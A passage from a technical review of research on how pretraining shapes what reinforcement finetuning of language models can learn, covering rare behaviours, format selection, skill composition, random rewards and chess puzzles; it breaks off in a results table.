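The failed runs also reduced the initial probability of the rare switch by between a quarter and a half. This differs from the vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues describe. The key works in most games but sometimes fails by bad luck, so many groups contain both wins and losses. There is therefore a learning signal, but it favours the key. A reward standard deviation well above zero does not guarantee that a model will learn a rare behaviour, because the variation in reward may come from something else.

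### The number of successful groups

To predict which runs would take off, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated, for every group in a run, the chance that at least one attempt would switch in time and win. The sum of these chances is the expected number of successful groups, D. It uses the base model's probabilities, so it is available before finetuning begins. A curve fitted to 400 runs gives the chance of taking off as

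$$P = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\exp(-5.75 + 3.47\log_{10} D)\right)$$

This gives a chance of about 10% at 10 groups, 50% at about 35 (the even odds mentioned earlier) and 90% at about 80. If the same curve applied to the story example, a run would have a one in ten chance, because 100,000 attempts there yield about ten successful groups.

The total number of attempts predicts takeoff less well than D, because a second success in a group adds little. At the most frequent level, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with the same number of attempts in groups of 256. The runs with groups of 256 had only 400 groups each, one per problem. When the researchers presented each of the 400 problems eight times, all 10 runs took off.

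The count also changes the meaning of the 90 failures. Sixty of those runs were at levels about ten or a hundred times rarer than 1 in 232. At 1 in 232, the researchers repeated the experiment with four and eight times the budget, and 15 of 20 runs succeeded. The curve predicts 15.1 successes, but the 400 runs used to fit it appear to include these 20, so the match is weaker evidence for the curve than it looks. The 15 successes matter more because they show that the earlier runs failed for lack of attempts. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that about 40 times the original budget would give even odds of success.

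This might explain one of the results on school problems. Raising their share of the finetuning data from 1% to 10% increases the number of school groups from about 2,000 to 20,000. At a given success rate, the expected number of successful groups also rises tenfold, which could easily move a run from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

Whether a run takes off also depends on how the attempts are distributed. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 times. The model's chance of success on a problem grows as it practises that problem, which D does not account for. Splitting a budget into several restarts from the base model made takeoff less likely. A single long run took off for 9 of 10 base models, while at least one of eight short runs did so for only 3 of 10, because each restart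 lost the earlier progress.

The threshold of 35 groups applies to one game and one training recipe. The researchers changed the recipe in twelve ways and made 910 runs, including those with the original settings. A lower learning rate, or plain gradient descent instead of Adam, required two to three times as many successful groups. A strong KL penalty, or GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, required about one and a half times as many. Model size made no detectable difference from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every setting, D predicted success better than the number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved. But a curve fitted to some settings did not reliably predict results for settings outside their range, such as lower learning rates. Someone with a new task can calculate D but will not know in advance how large it needs to be.

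### Forecasting the result from the pretraining loss

Calculating D requires knowing which behaviour the task needs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a much more general measurement, the pretraining loss on held-out text, can predict the result. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, encoded with a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They then applied SFT on synthetic reasoning consisting of possible continuations of the game, followed by GRPO on chess puzzles. The model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of a puzzle's solution.

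The analysis of reinforcement finetuning uses 36 runs at four model sizes from 20 to 680 million parameters. For puzzles of medium difficulty, the researchers describe pass@1 after finetuning as

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{ref}}$$

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute spent on reinforcement finetuning. The reference amount $C_{ref}$ is $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. The first term is the performance at $C_{ref}$, and the second gives the performance added by each tenfold increase in compute.

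The fitted first term is $f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$, so small differences in loss have large effects. It predicts about 14% after finetuning for a model with a loss of 0.55 and about 24% for one with a loss of 0.50. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to perform better after finetuning, with a rank correlation between loss and performance of −0.93 at the lowest amount of compute considered and −0.99 at the highest.

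The −0.99 depends partly on extrapolated performance. The researchers fitted a line to each run and read its performance off that line at $10^{20}$ operations. Given the number of steps and the maximum output length, the 20-million-parameter models can have received at most about a tenth of that compute. The law used to extrapolate their performance assumes that gains continue at the same rate, but they must eventually level off.

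The second term also grew with pretraining. Models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during finetuning, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of the token count and the rate of improvement. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in finetuning compute. The rate of improvement was harder to predict than the level of performance. On easy puzzles, strong models approached the maximum score, so they appeared to improve slowly.

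Shen and colleagues checked the law by leaving out one run at a time. Its typical error was about 1 percentage point when they used the measured pretraining loss and about 2 when they predicted the loss from the model's size and token count. When they left out all the runs at 680 million parameters, the error for those runs was about 5 points. The law is therefore useful for planning within the tested range, but much less certain for models a hundred times larger.

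For the 20-million-parameter model, the best split of the compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement finetuning shifted as the budget grew, with finetuning's share rising from 5% to 32%. With little compute, a longer finetuning phase could not make up for a weak base model. For the larger models, pass@16 hardly improved during finetuning, and extra pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

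These results can be reconciled with the argument of Chen and colleagues that average loss can hide poor coverage. Here the held-out text consists entirely of chess, so the loss measures how well the model predicts moves, which is what the puzzles require. For a task that hardly resembles the corpus, one would have to measure the loss on text from the task itself, and nobody has shown that the law would then hold.

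### How rare the "tail" moves were

Shen and colleagues also examined how finetuning changed the probabilities of individual moves. If finetuning only sharpened the model's existing preferences, raising all the move probabilities to the same power and rescaling them would reproduce the change. For a model with 50 million parameters, the best-fitting power explained only 17% of the change by step 750, and the amount of sharpening varied widely between positions.

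On easy puzzles, finetuning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a low probability into the model's top three, which the researchers call tail discovery. It also more often strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. These mixed effects may explain why pass@1 improved while pass@16 often did not.

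A move counted as in the tail if its initial probability was below 5%, but such moves can still appear often during finetuning. The runs used groups of eight attempts, so a move with a probability of 4% would appear in about 28% of groups, and one with a probability of 1% in about 8%. The model would also have to find the remaining moves to earn the reward, but these cases are still far from a success probability of 0.0001. Tail discovery is good evidence that reinforcement finetuning can promote moves the model rarely chose, but it provides little evidence about moves the model practically never chose.

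One of the paper's examples also shows how much SFT can contribute. On a hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement finetuning then made the right one the most likely. Without SFT, the model would have tried the right move far less often during reinforcement finetuning.

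### The same measurements in mathematics

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions of the model from different points in pretraining, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and GRPO training on mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again performed better after finetuning, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

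All 14 versions come from a single pretraining run, so the loss falls as the number of tokens rises, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It is a useful check that the chess results are not specific to chess, but its corpus suits the task, so it does not test what happens when the two differ.

Reinforcement finetuning can work after a small amount of pretraining if the task is easier. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to early versions of another 1-billion-parameter model, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It worked on versions pretrained on as few as 4 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens, it gave better pass@1 than SFT and about the same as SFT followed by reinforcement finetuning. SFT did better on pass@8 and pass@32 when many correct solutions were available to learn from. The paper recommends the base model's pass@k as a simple indicator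 of whether reinforcement finetuning will succeed. Measuring it requires no special knowledge of the corpus.

Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found only limited gains when they started from weakly pretrained chess models. The two results are compatible if even an early language model occasionally solves a GSM8K problem, while an early chess model almost never completes a puzzle of several moves. In that case, the amount of pretraining needed depends on how soon the model begins to have occasional successes on the task.

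### Which of several known formats wins

When a pretraining corpus contains several ways to answer the same question, reinforcement finetuning tends to make the model settle on one. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are short Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 also use code but in a different layout, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. These formats are easy to recognise, so the researchers could track which collection each answer resembled.

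They finetuned the models with PPO on GSM8K questions, giving a reward of 1 for the right answer. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM layout within one pass over the questions, and its accuracy rose fastest during this switch. The share of questions for which the most common of 64 answers was correct rose by about 5 points, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. A stronger KL penalty preserved some ordinary-language answers and kept pass@64 stable, while pass@1 was about the same.

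Finetuning sometimes made a less common answer format dominant. In one model, 62% of answers initially followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, but finetuning shifted the model to TinyGSM, which was usually the most accurate format for models of this size. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the corpus left the initial shares similar, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But after finetuning, the model used mainly OpenMathInstruct1, and its final accuracy was lower.

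That failure is hard to explain from the starting probabilities alone. If each format's accuracy had stayed fixed, exact policy gradients would eventually have favoured the more accurate format. Either the accuracies must have changed during training, or noise in the early updates must have pushed the model towards the less accurate one. A base model's initial success rate therefore does not fully determine what it will learn.

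Model size also affected which format finetuning favoured. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same three collections shifted towards ordinary language, although this was initially its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in ordinary language. Finetuning on GSM8K also improved these larger models' results on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Pass@1 rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for a model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, and from 4.8% to 9.6% for one pretrained on TinyGSM alone. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems derived from the same source as MATH-500, which probably explains most of the difference in starting scores. On recent problems from AIME, a much harder competition, pass@1 hardly changed.

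The researchers also tried Expert Iteration, which collects the model's correct answers, uses them for SFT, and repeats the process. It shifted the formats less than PPO did and gave lower accuracy. A model pretrained with eight passes over TinyGSM scored below 45% on GSM8K after three rounds of Expert Iteration, compared with 60% after PPO. Each round started again from the original base model, which the researchers think slowed the shift. This fits the finding from the puzzle game that restarts waste progress.

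The successful formats in these experiments were common from the start. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a case where the useful format is rare. The task is to say whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Most examples in the corpus are short, but a few include a long chain of intermediate steps. Next-token training alone would need an extreme amount of data or compute to solve the task. Reinforcement finetuning then makes long responses more common, and the model generalises to new strings. For a simplified linear model, the paper proves that this two-stage training works efficiently as long as the share of long examples is not exponentially small in d.

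This is easier than it sounds because the answer is yes or no. A model that guesses is right half the time, so it always receives some reward, and long responses earn reward more often because they are right more often.

### Differences between these worlds and real pretraining

The studies vary different things, and only one of them comes close to the original claim about unfamiliar text.

| Study | What the researchers varied in pretraining | How the finetuning task differs from the corpus |
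|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of short school problems; range of difficulty | Longer problems, in one test also in a rarely seen story |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | How often players switch tools early | Same game, but the reward favours a rare action |
| Shen and colleagues | Model size and amount of text | Puzzles taken from the same game, with reasoning added by SFT |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mixture of solution formats | Hardly at all, since the corpus includes problems generated from GSM8K |

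In the puzzle game, some pairs of obstacle and tool appeared in only 900 of the 9 million games, or 0.01%. When switching tools was common across the corpus, the model could apply that general habit to these rare pairs, and finetuning raised its performance on them to the level of the others. In the school experiment, however, ten times as much exposure was not enough, and the model apparently could not apply its skill with long zoo problems to schools.

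It is unclear how such shares translate to a real corpus. One percent of a 10-billion-token corpus is 100 million tokens, which would be only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Zhang and colleagues kept the size of the corpus fixed, so their experiment does not show whether the share or the absolute number of tokens matters. If the absolute number matters, large models may have enough exposure to many subjects that make up a tiny part of their training text.

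Experiments with narrow corpora probably overstate how much new wording harms a large model. A model trained only on synthetic arithmetic has no other source of information about schools, whereas a general language model has also been trained on news, fiction and textbooks that describe them. Other features of these experiments make finetuning look easier than it is on real tasks. The puzzle game has a vocabulary of 108 tokens and lists the valid actions at every step, and chess puzzles have one exact solution that a program can check. A real task often requires a much longer output, so the probability of success may be far lower than in any of these experiments.

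Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried their game on OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented 7-billion-parameter language model. On single decisions, its final version behaved much as they expected, switching less readily when it had a stronger prior belief about the right tool. But it won only 60% of ordinary games, and almost all its losses came from replies that were not valid actions. They therefore couldn't run reinforcement finetuning on it, and the count of successful groups remains untested in a model with ordinary pretraining.

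## Experiments that change an existing model's starting point

Researchers who train a model from scratch know its corpus, but that corpus covers very little. Other researchers start from a released language model with ordinary pretraining. They use extra training to create versions in which the desired output is more or less likely, then run the same reinforcement finetuning on each version and compare the results. Such experiments can show whether the output's rarity is what holds finetuning back, provided the extra training doesn't change anything else that matters. They can't explain why the output was rare in the original model, because its corpus is usually unknown.

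### One sentence at different starting probabilities

Clay and colleagues made two modified versions of each of their four Qwen models. The suppressed version never wrote the *Forrest Gump* line. They finetuned the boosted version on a mixture of 20% that line and 80% other film quotes. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the line.

| Model | Unmodified, before | After sparse reward | After dense reward | Boosted, before | Boosted, after sparse reward |
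|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | over 98 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |

The four unmodified models rank in the same order after training as before, but they differ in size and generation as well as in starting probability. The comparison within each row, between a model and its boosted version, is better evidence. Qwen2-1.5B barely moved from 0.31%, while its boosted version, which started at 8%, reached 92.5%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B failed completely, and its boosted version succeeded completely. However, the boosted versions had also practised writing film quotes in general, and a version finetuned only on the other quotes would have shown how much that helped.

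Clay and colleagues describe the sparse-reward run of Qwen3-1.7B as a complete failure, although its success rate rose twentyfold. The run may have needed more time. Qwen2-7B spent about 40 steps on a plateau before its reward rose sharply. If the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the initial success rate, as it is for the plain expected reward, Qwen3-1.7B would need about 290 steps. With GRPO's weighting, it would need about 110.

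The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. It helped the two models that started at 0.3–0.5%, but not Qwen3-8B or any of the suppressed models. Most unrelated sentences are probably about equally far from the target, and getting a few more letters right doesn't lead the model to it. An exact copy also earns barely more reward than a near miss. The target spells "youre" without an apostrophe, and an output that adds one still scores 0.986.

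### Partial credit on a competition problem

The other task was to count the integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so the solutions lie on two lines, with 67 pairs on one and 51 on the other. Both lines contain (0, 0), so the answer is 117, and a solver who counts that pair twice gets 118.

For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model judged whether an attempt had completed each of five steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The answer 118 earned 0.6 and the right answer earned 1. Attempts lost points for going in circles and for omitting the box around the final answer. The researchers could write such a reward only because they knew the solution. The jump from 3.9% to 92.2% doesn't show that the model got better at similar problems.

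With the sparse reward, the model's success rate rose from 5 to 13 in 128 samples, which could almost be chance. This is surprising, because Qwen2-7B started at about the same rate on the film line and learned it almost perfectly. A starting probability of about 4% evidently did not determine the outcome by itself. Differences between the models and the training settings may explain the gap. It may also matter that every success on the film line contains the same words, whereas correct answers to the maths problem can follow different derivations, some of them faulty, which would make the parameter updates from different successes less consistent.

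The suppressed model's average reward was about 0.6, which is the most that a wrong answer can earn, because the rewards for the five steps add up to exactly 0.6. The model had apparently recovered almost the whole solution but still failed to give the answer 117, which the suppression had trained it to avoid. General damage to its algebra is therefore an unlikely explanation. But this also makes the suppressed model a poor stand-in for one that lacks relevant pretraining, because a model that has never seen a topic hasn't been trained to avoid the right answer.

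In Clay and colleagues' experiments, dense rewards worked from starting rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, but failed in every case where the measured rate was zero. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a good dense reward can teach behaviour with a vanishingly small probability under the base model.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model can have every skill that a task requires and still almost never combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this using invented functions that transform strings, with uninformative names such as func_16. They first taught a language model to predict each function's output with the definition in the prompt. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement finetuning, rewarding the model only for a correct final string.

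Reinforcement finetuning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training problems included one function applied to the output of another, the model learned to combine functions and could then handle longer chains than it had trained on. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into a target number, as long as the model already knew the game's basic operations.

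This is good evidence that reinforcement finetuning can build something new from existing parts, but not that it can do so without any initial successes. An online summary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that repeated sampling from the starting model partly closed the gap to the finetuned model on two-function problems, so the starting model must already have solved some of them.

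Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what happens when such successes are missing. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, each separately. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. All copies then had the same GRPO training on problems with two to four operations. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

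| Model | Combined examples | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| | 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 |
| | 300 | 19.2 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| | 300 | 96.0 | 98.9 |

Before GRPO, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but without examples that combined the operations, none solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. The two Qwen models then learned nothing from GRPO. Gemma did learn, probably because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, as Qu found in the training logs. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, or about 0.005%, half the rate in the story example.

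Gemma could probably learn from so few successes because they were concentrated on easier problems. A problem that a model solves once in 64 attempts has a success rate of roughly 1.6%, which is high enough to produce a training signal. Progress on these problems could carry over to the rest. Testing only held-out problems would have missed these easier ones.

Qu also trained models on only the rotation and then gave them 300 combined examples. They still failed at the addition when tested on it alone, but solved 0.1–0.5% of the combined problems, and GRPO raised this to 17–40%. This seems to conflict with *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which argues that reinforcement finetuning creates new combinations only when the model has the individual skills. However, the test of addition alone may have missed a skill that the models could use only within the combined problems. Whether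 a model ever produced a complete solution predicted the result better than whether it passed tests of the individual skills.

Other experiments, like Qu's, found that models need some initial examples of combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement finetuning extended a model's ability from two-part algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but achieved nothing when the preceding SFT contained no combined problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), finetuning a model directly on chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combined functions brought accuracy to 40–48%, and reinforcement finetuning then raised it to about 50–61% with half the token budget.

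### Teaching Llama to check its work

The extra training in these experiments showed the model correct solutions. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) instead changed how a model worked on a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, in which the model has to make a target number from a given set of numbers. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

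Before reinforcement finetuning, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed these behaviours, and finetuned Llama on a small number of them. Llama then matched Qwen after the same reinforcement finetuning. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, Llama still scored 30–35%.

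A model that checks a result and tries again gets several chances at the answer within one output. Reinforcement finetuning can make the model do this more often and for longer, but it has less to reinforce in a model that guesses once. The initial success rate didn't reveal this difference. Gandhi and colleagues call these behaviours necessary for using longer reasoning effectively, but Llama improved somewhat without them, so "very helpful" is a safer description.

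In a less task-specific intervention, the researchers selected mathematical web pages that showed the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. This again brought Llama up to Qwen's level on Countdown. Pages without the behaviours, rewritten by the same model, helped little, so the gain is unlikely to have come just from more mathematics or from Qwen's writing style. However, these experiments cover only two small models and a single game in which trying many combinations is an unusually good strategy.

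### Mid-training on billions of tokens

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, made a similar comparison using ordinary mathematics problems and far more extra training. They ran GRPO with 16 attempts per problem on the same two base models. Qwen2.5-3B improved on every benchmark, while Llama-3.2-3B improved only slightly on most and got worse on GSM8K. Llama's outputs typically began with a boxed final answer and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit, so there was little good reasoning to reinforce.

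The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different mixtures of text and repeated the reinforcement finetuning.

- MegaMath-Web-Pro, a set of mathematical web pages, led to large gains. FineMath-4plus, another such set, helped only marginally, and the model still wrote a boxed answer followed by repetition.
- Adding questions with long worked reasoning improved the results further but made training unstable. A different prompt and a gradually increasing length limit helped.
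- Questions with short solutions added nothing to the web pages alone until the mixture also contained about 1% general instruction-following data.

More mid-training also helped. Versions mid-trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens had about the same benchmark scores before reinforcement finetuning, but the 100-billion version did better afterwards. The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion that included more worked solutions. With this recipe, the 3-billion-parameter Llama roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement finetuning.

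Much of the improvement came before reinforcement finetuning. In the version with long worked reasoning, mid-training raised Llama's score from 30% to 56% on GSM8K and from 7% to 26% on MATH-500. In pilot experiments, questions closer to the target benchmarks gave better results, so the researchers chose such questions for the last stage. Mid-training therefore brought the model's training text closer to the task, as well as giving the model more practice in mathematics. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues with synthetic problems. Wang and colleagues leave separating the effects of format and content to future work.

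### Equal accuracy, different results

A developer can also change the starting point by choosing an earlier or later checkpoint. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement finetuning to checkpoints from the pretraining and mid-training of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The task was newly generated arithmetic word problems. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The last pretraining checkpoint, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% but gained 79.5 percentage points on average.

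The initial accuracies come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while reinforcement finetuning learns from random samples. Two checkpoints can have the same greedy accuracy even if one often produces the right answer when sampled and the other hardly ever does. This result is therefore a weaker objection than it seems to the idea that the initial success probability determines the outcome of finetuning. Mao and colleagues leave pass@k for future work, so the results don't show how much of the difference between checkpoints it would explain.

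A checkpoint's readiness for reinforcement finetuning also depends on the task. Finetuning the OLMo-2 checkpoint from 462 billion tokens brought it to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on the arithmetic problems. Guesses are right a quarter of the time on the invented-fact questions, so rewards were never rare there.

Mid-training was not necessary for arithmetic, since finetuning the model straight after pretraining already worked well, but it changed how the model responded to rewards that carried no information.

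### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards of 0 or 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards were based on the correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

Qwen's existing abilities partly explain this. Its accuracy started at 49.4%, well above the near-zero success rates that worry Razin and colleagues. In 65% of its answers it reasoned partly by writing Python code, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points. Shao and colleagues also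 raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, by making each answer start with a sentence saying it would use Python.

Why random rewards should favour the more common style is less clear. GRPO's advantages average zero when the rewards are random, so one would expect the updates to cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to rise to 1.08 to reach the upper limit, which is impossible. Clipping therefore restricts only decreases in its probability, stopping them at 0.72. As a result, random updates tend to make likely tokens more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains varied randomly from run to run.

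Others dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites evidence that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. Memorised tests can't fully explain the gains, though, because Mao and colleagues saw improvement on newly generated problems. At the first mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, and half of the eight runs reached 59–77.5%. The effect was erratic, and average gains exceeded 10 points at only three of twelve mid-training checkpoints.

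Mao and colleagues also trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had generated the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint had generated them, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The starting model thus affects training through the outputs it samples and through how it changes when trained on them, but p reflects only the first effect.

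The choice of prompts matters too. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen's gains with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied chat prompts the model hardly improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. Because the varied set was also a hundred times larger, the difference may be due to less repetition as well as greater variety. For a finetuned version of OLMo 3, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut GSM8K accuracy from 86% to about 32%.

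An increase in a benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from its reward, especially if the model is Qwen and the task is mathematics. Random rewards are also unlikely to help on tasks unlike the pretraining text, because they seem to help when the model's common habits are good. On NarrativeQA, where the common habit was to continue the story, random rewards would presumably strengthen that habit.

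## Reinforcement finetuning in domains that pretraining covers thinly

In many of the experiments on existing models, researchers deliberately made an output rare or common. Chess, Fortran and Bengali mathematics are probably rare already, since each likely makes up well under 1% of a general model's training text. Several groups have applied reinforcement finetuning to such subjects, and the results range from no learning to large gains.

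### Chess puzzles with sparse and dense rewards

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to solve chess puzzles. They split Lichess puzzles into about 19,200 positions, each paired with its best move. The prompt gave the position in FEN, a compact notation for chess boards, listed every legal move and asked for the best one. They ran GRPO for 150 steps, each with 128 positions and eight attempts per position, so each model saw every position once.

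The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. That network has 270 million parameters and solves 95.4% of the puzzles on its own. The models also received small bonuses for using the answer format and for writing in English.

The test used 10,000 other puzzles, and a model had to find every move of a solution. Dense reward generally worked better than sparse reward and better than SFT on the best moves. With sparse reward, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B failed completely. But even with dense reward, accuracy levelled off at 25–30%. Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60–80% and cite a result of 66.5% for specialised chess models rated 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player.

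It is not obvious why sparse reward failed, because even random guessing should succeed often enough for GRPO to learn something. Five positions printed in the paper have between 18 and 44 legal moves. A model that picked a listed move at random would be right 2–6% of the time, and 17–37% of its groups of eight responses would contain a success. The base models may have started below this rate if they often failed to give a move in the required format.

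The training also seems to have damaged the two failed models. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-3B answered one puzzle with a few sentences of near-nonsense and no move, and Llama produced a long string of unrelated words. The training objective included a small entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. If every answer in most groups earned the same reward, little would have opposed this bonus, and it could have driven the models towards gibberish. This is only a guess, but the possibility means that the sparse-reward runs don't isolate the effect of rare successes.

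### Why a better reward did not remove the ceiling

A lack of reward variation can't easily explain the plateau under dense reward. The chess network scores good and bad moves differently, and final accuracy was about the same when the researchers rewarded a move's rank among the legal moves instead of its winning chance. Finding good moves by chance was not very difficult either, since a position had only a few dozen legal moves. But each position came up only once, so the models could improve only by learning something that applied to other boards, which is hard for a model that can't follow what is happening on the board.

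Hwang and colleagues gave three language models a chess position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position as a FEN string. All three models scored 0%, as did their instruction-tuned versions. The test is strict, because a FEN string also records details such as castling rights, so a model could place every piece correctly and still fail. In an easier test, the models had to choose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions were right 52–54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

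Before reinforcement finetuning, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama on about 1,000 chess analyses by OpenAI's o3 model. Both models then wrote much more thorough analyses, but their performance reached a similar plateau, and Llama did worse than it had without the o3 examples. A thousand examples can teach a style of analysis but probably not the game itself, so this result is consistent with the models lacking knowledge of chess.

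The models learned nothing meaningful when the prompt left out the list of legal moves. They also did much worse when the moves were in UCI notation (g1f3) instead of standard notation (Nf3). Hwang and colleagues suspect that standard notation is more common in pretraining text, which would make this a rare example of unfamiliar notation hurting reinforcement finetuning when the task stays the same. However, standard notation also contains hints that UCI notation lacks, because it marks captures with an x, checks with a plus sign and checkmate with a hash sign. In one of the printed puzzles, the winning move appears in the list as Qg7#, so a model could choose it without understanding the position.

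Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for the plateau, but Hwang and colleagues infer from the models' failures that pretraining covered chess thinly. They did not measure how much chess the pretraining text contained, or repeat the finetuning on a model pretrained on more of it. They cite ChessLLM, a language model that reached a rating of 1788 after finetuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games, so language models can play fairly well once they have been trained on enough chess.

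The runs were also short. In the models that Shen and colleagues pretrained on chess games, each tenfold increase in finetuning compute added a roughly constant number of percentage points. Performance that improves this way can look flat after 150 steps even though it is still rising.

### More legal moves but no better ones

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a follow-up with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, found a similar ceiling. Kshirsagar first trained the model with SFT on 12,002 positions, each with the best move and a written explanation. In the GRPO stage, an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate earned −1. A legal move earned between 0 and 1, depending on how much worse it was than the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. Kshirsagar also trained a version with latent reasoning, in which internal vectors replace part of the written explanation. The table gives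 the results on 100 test positions.

| Model | Legal moves | Best moves | False claims of checkmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, SFT only | 38 | 9 | 28 |
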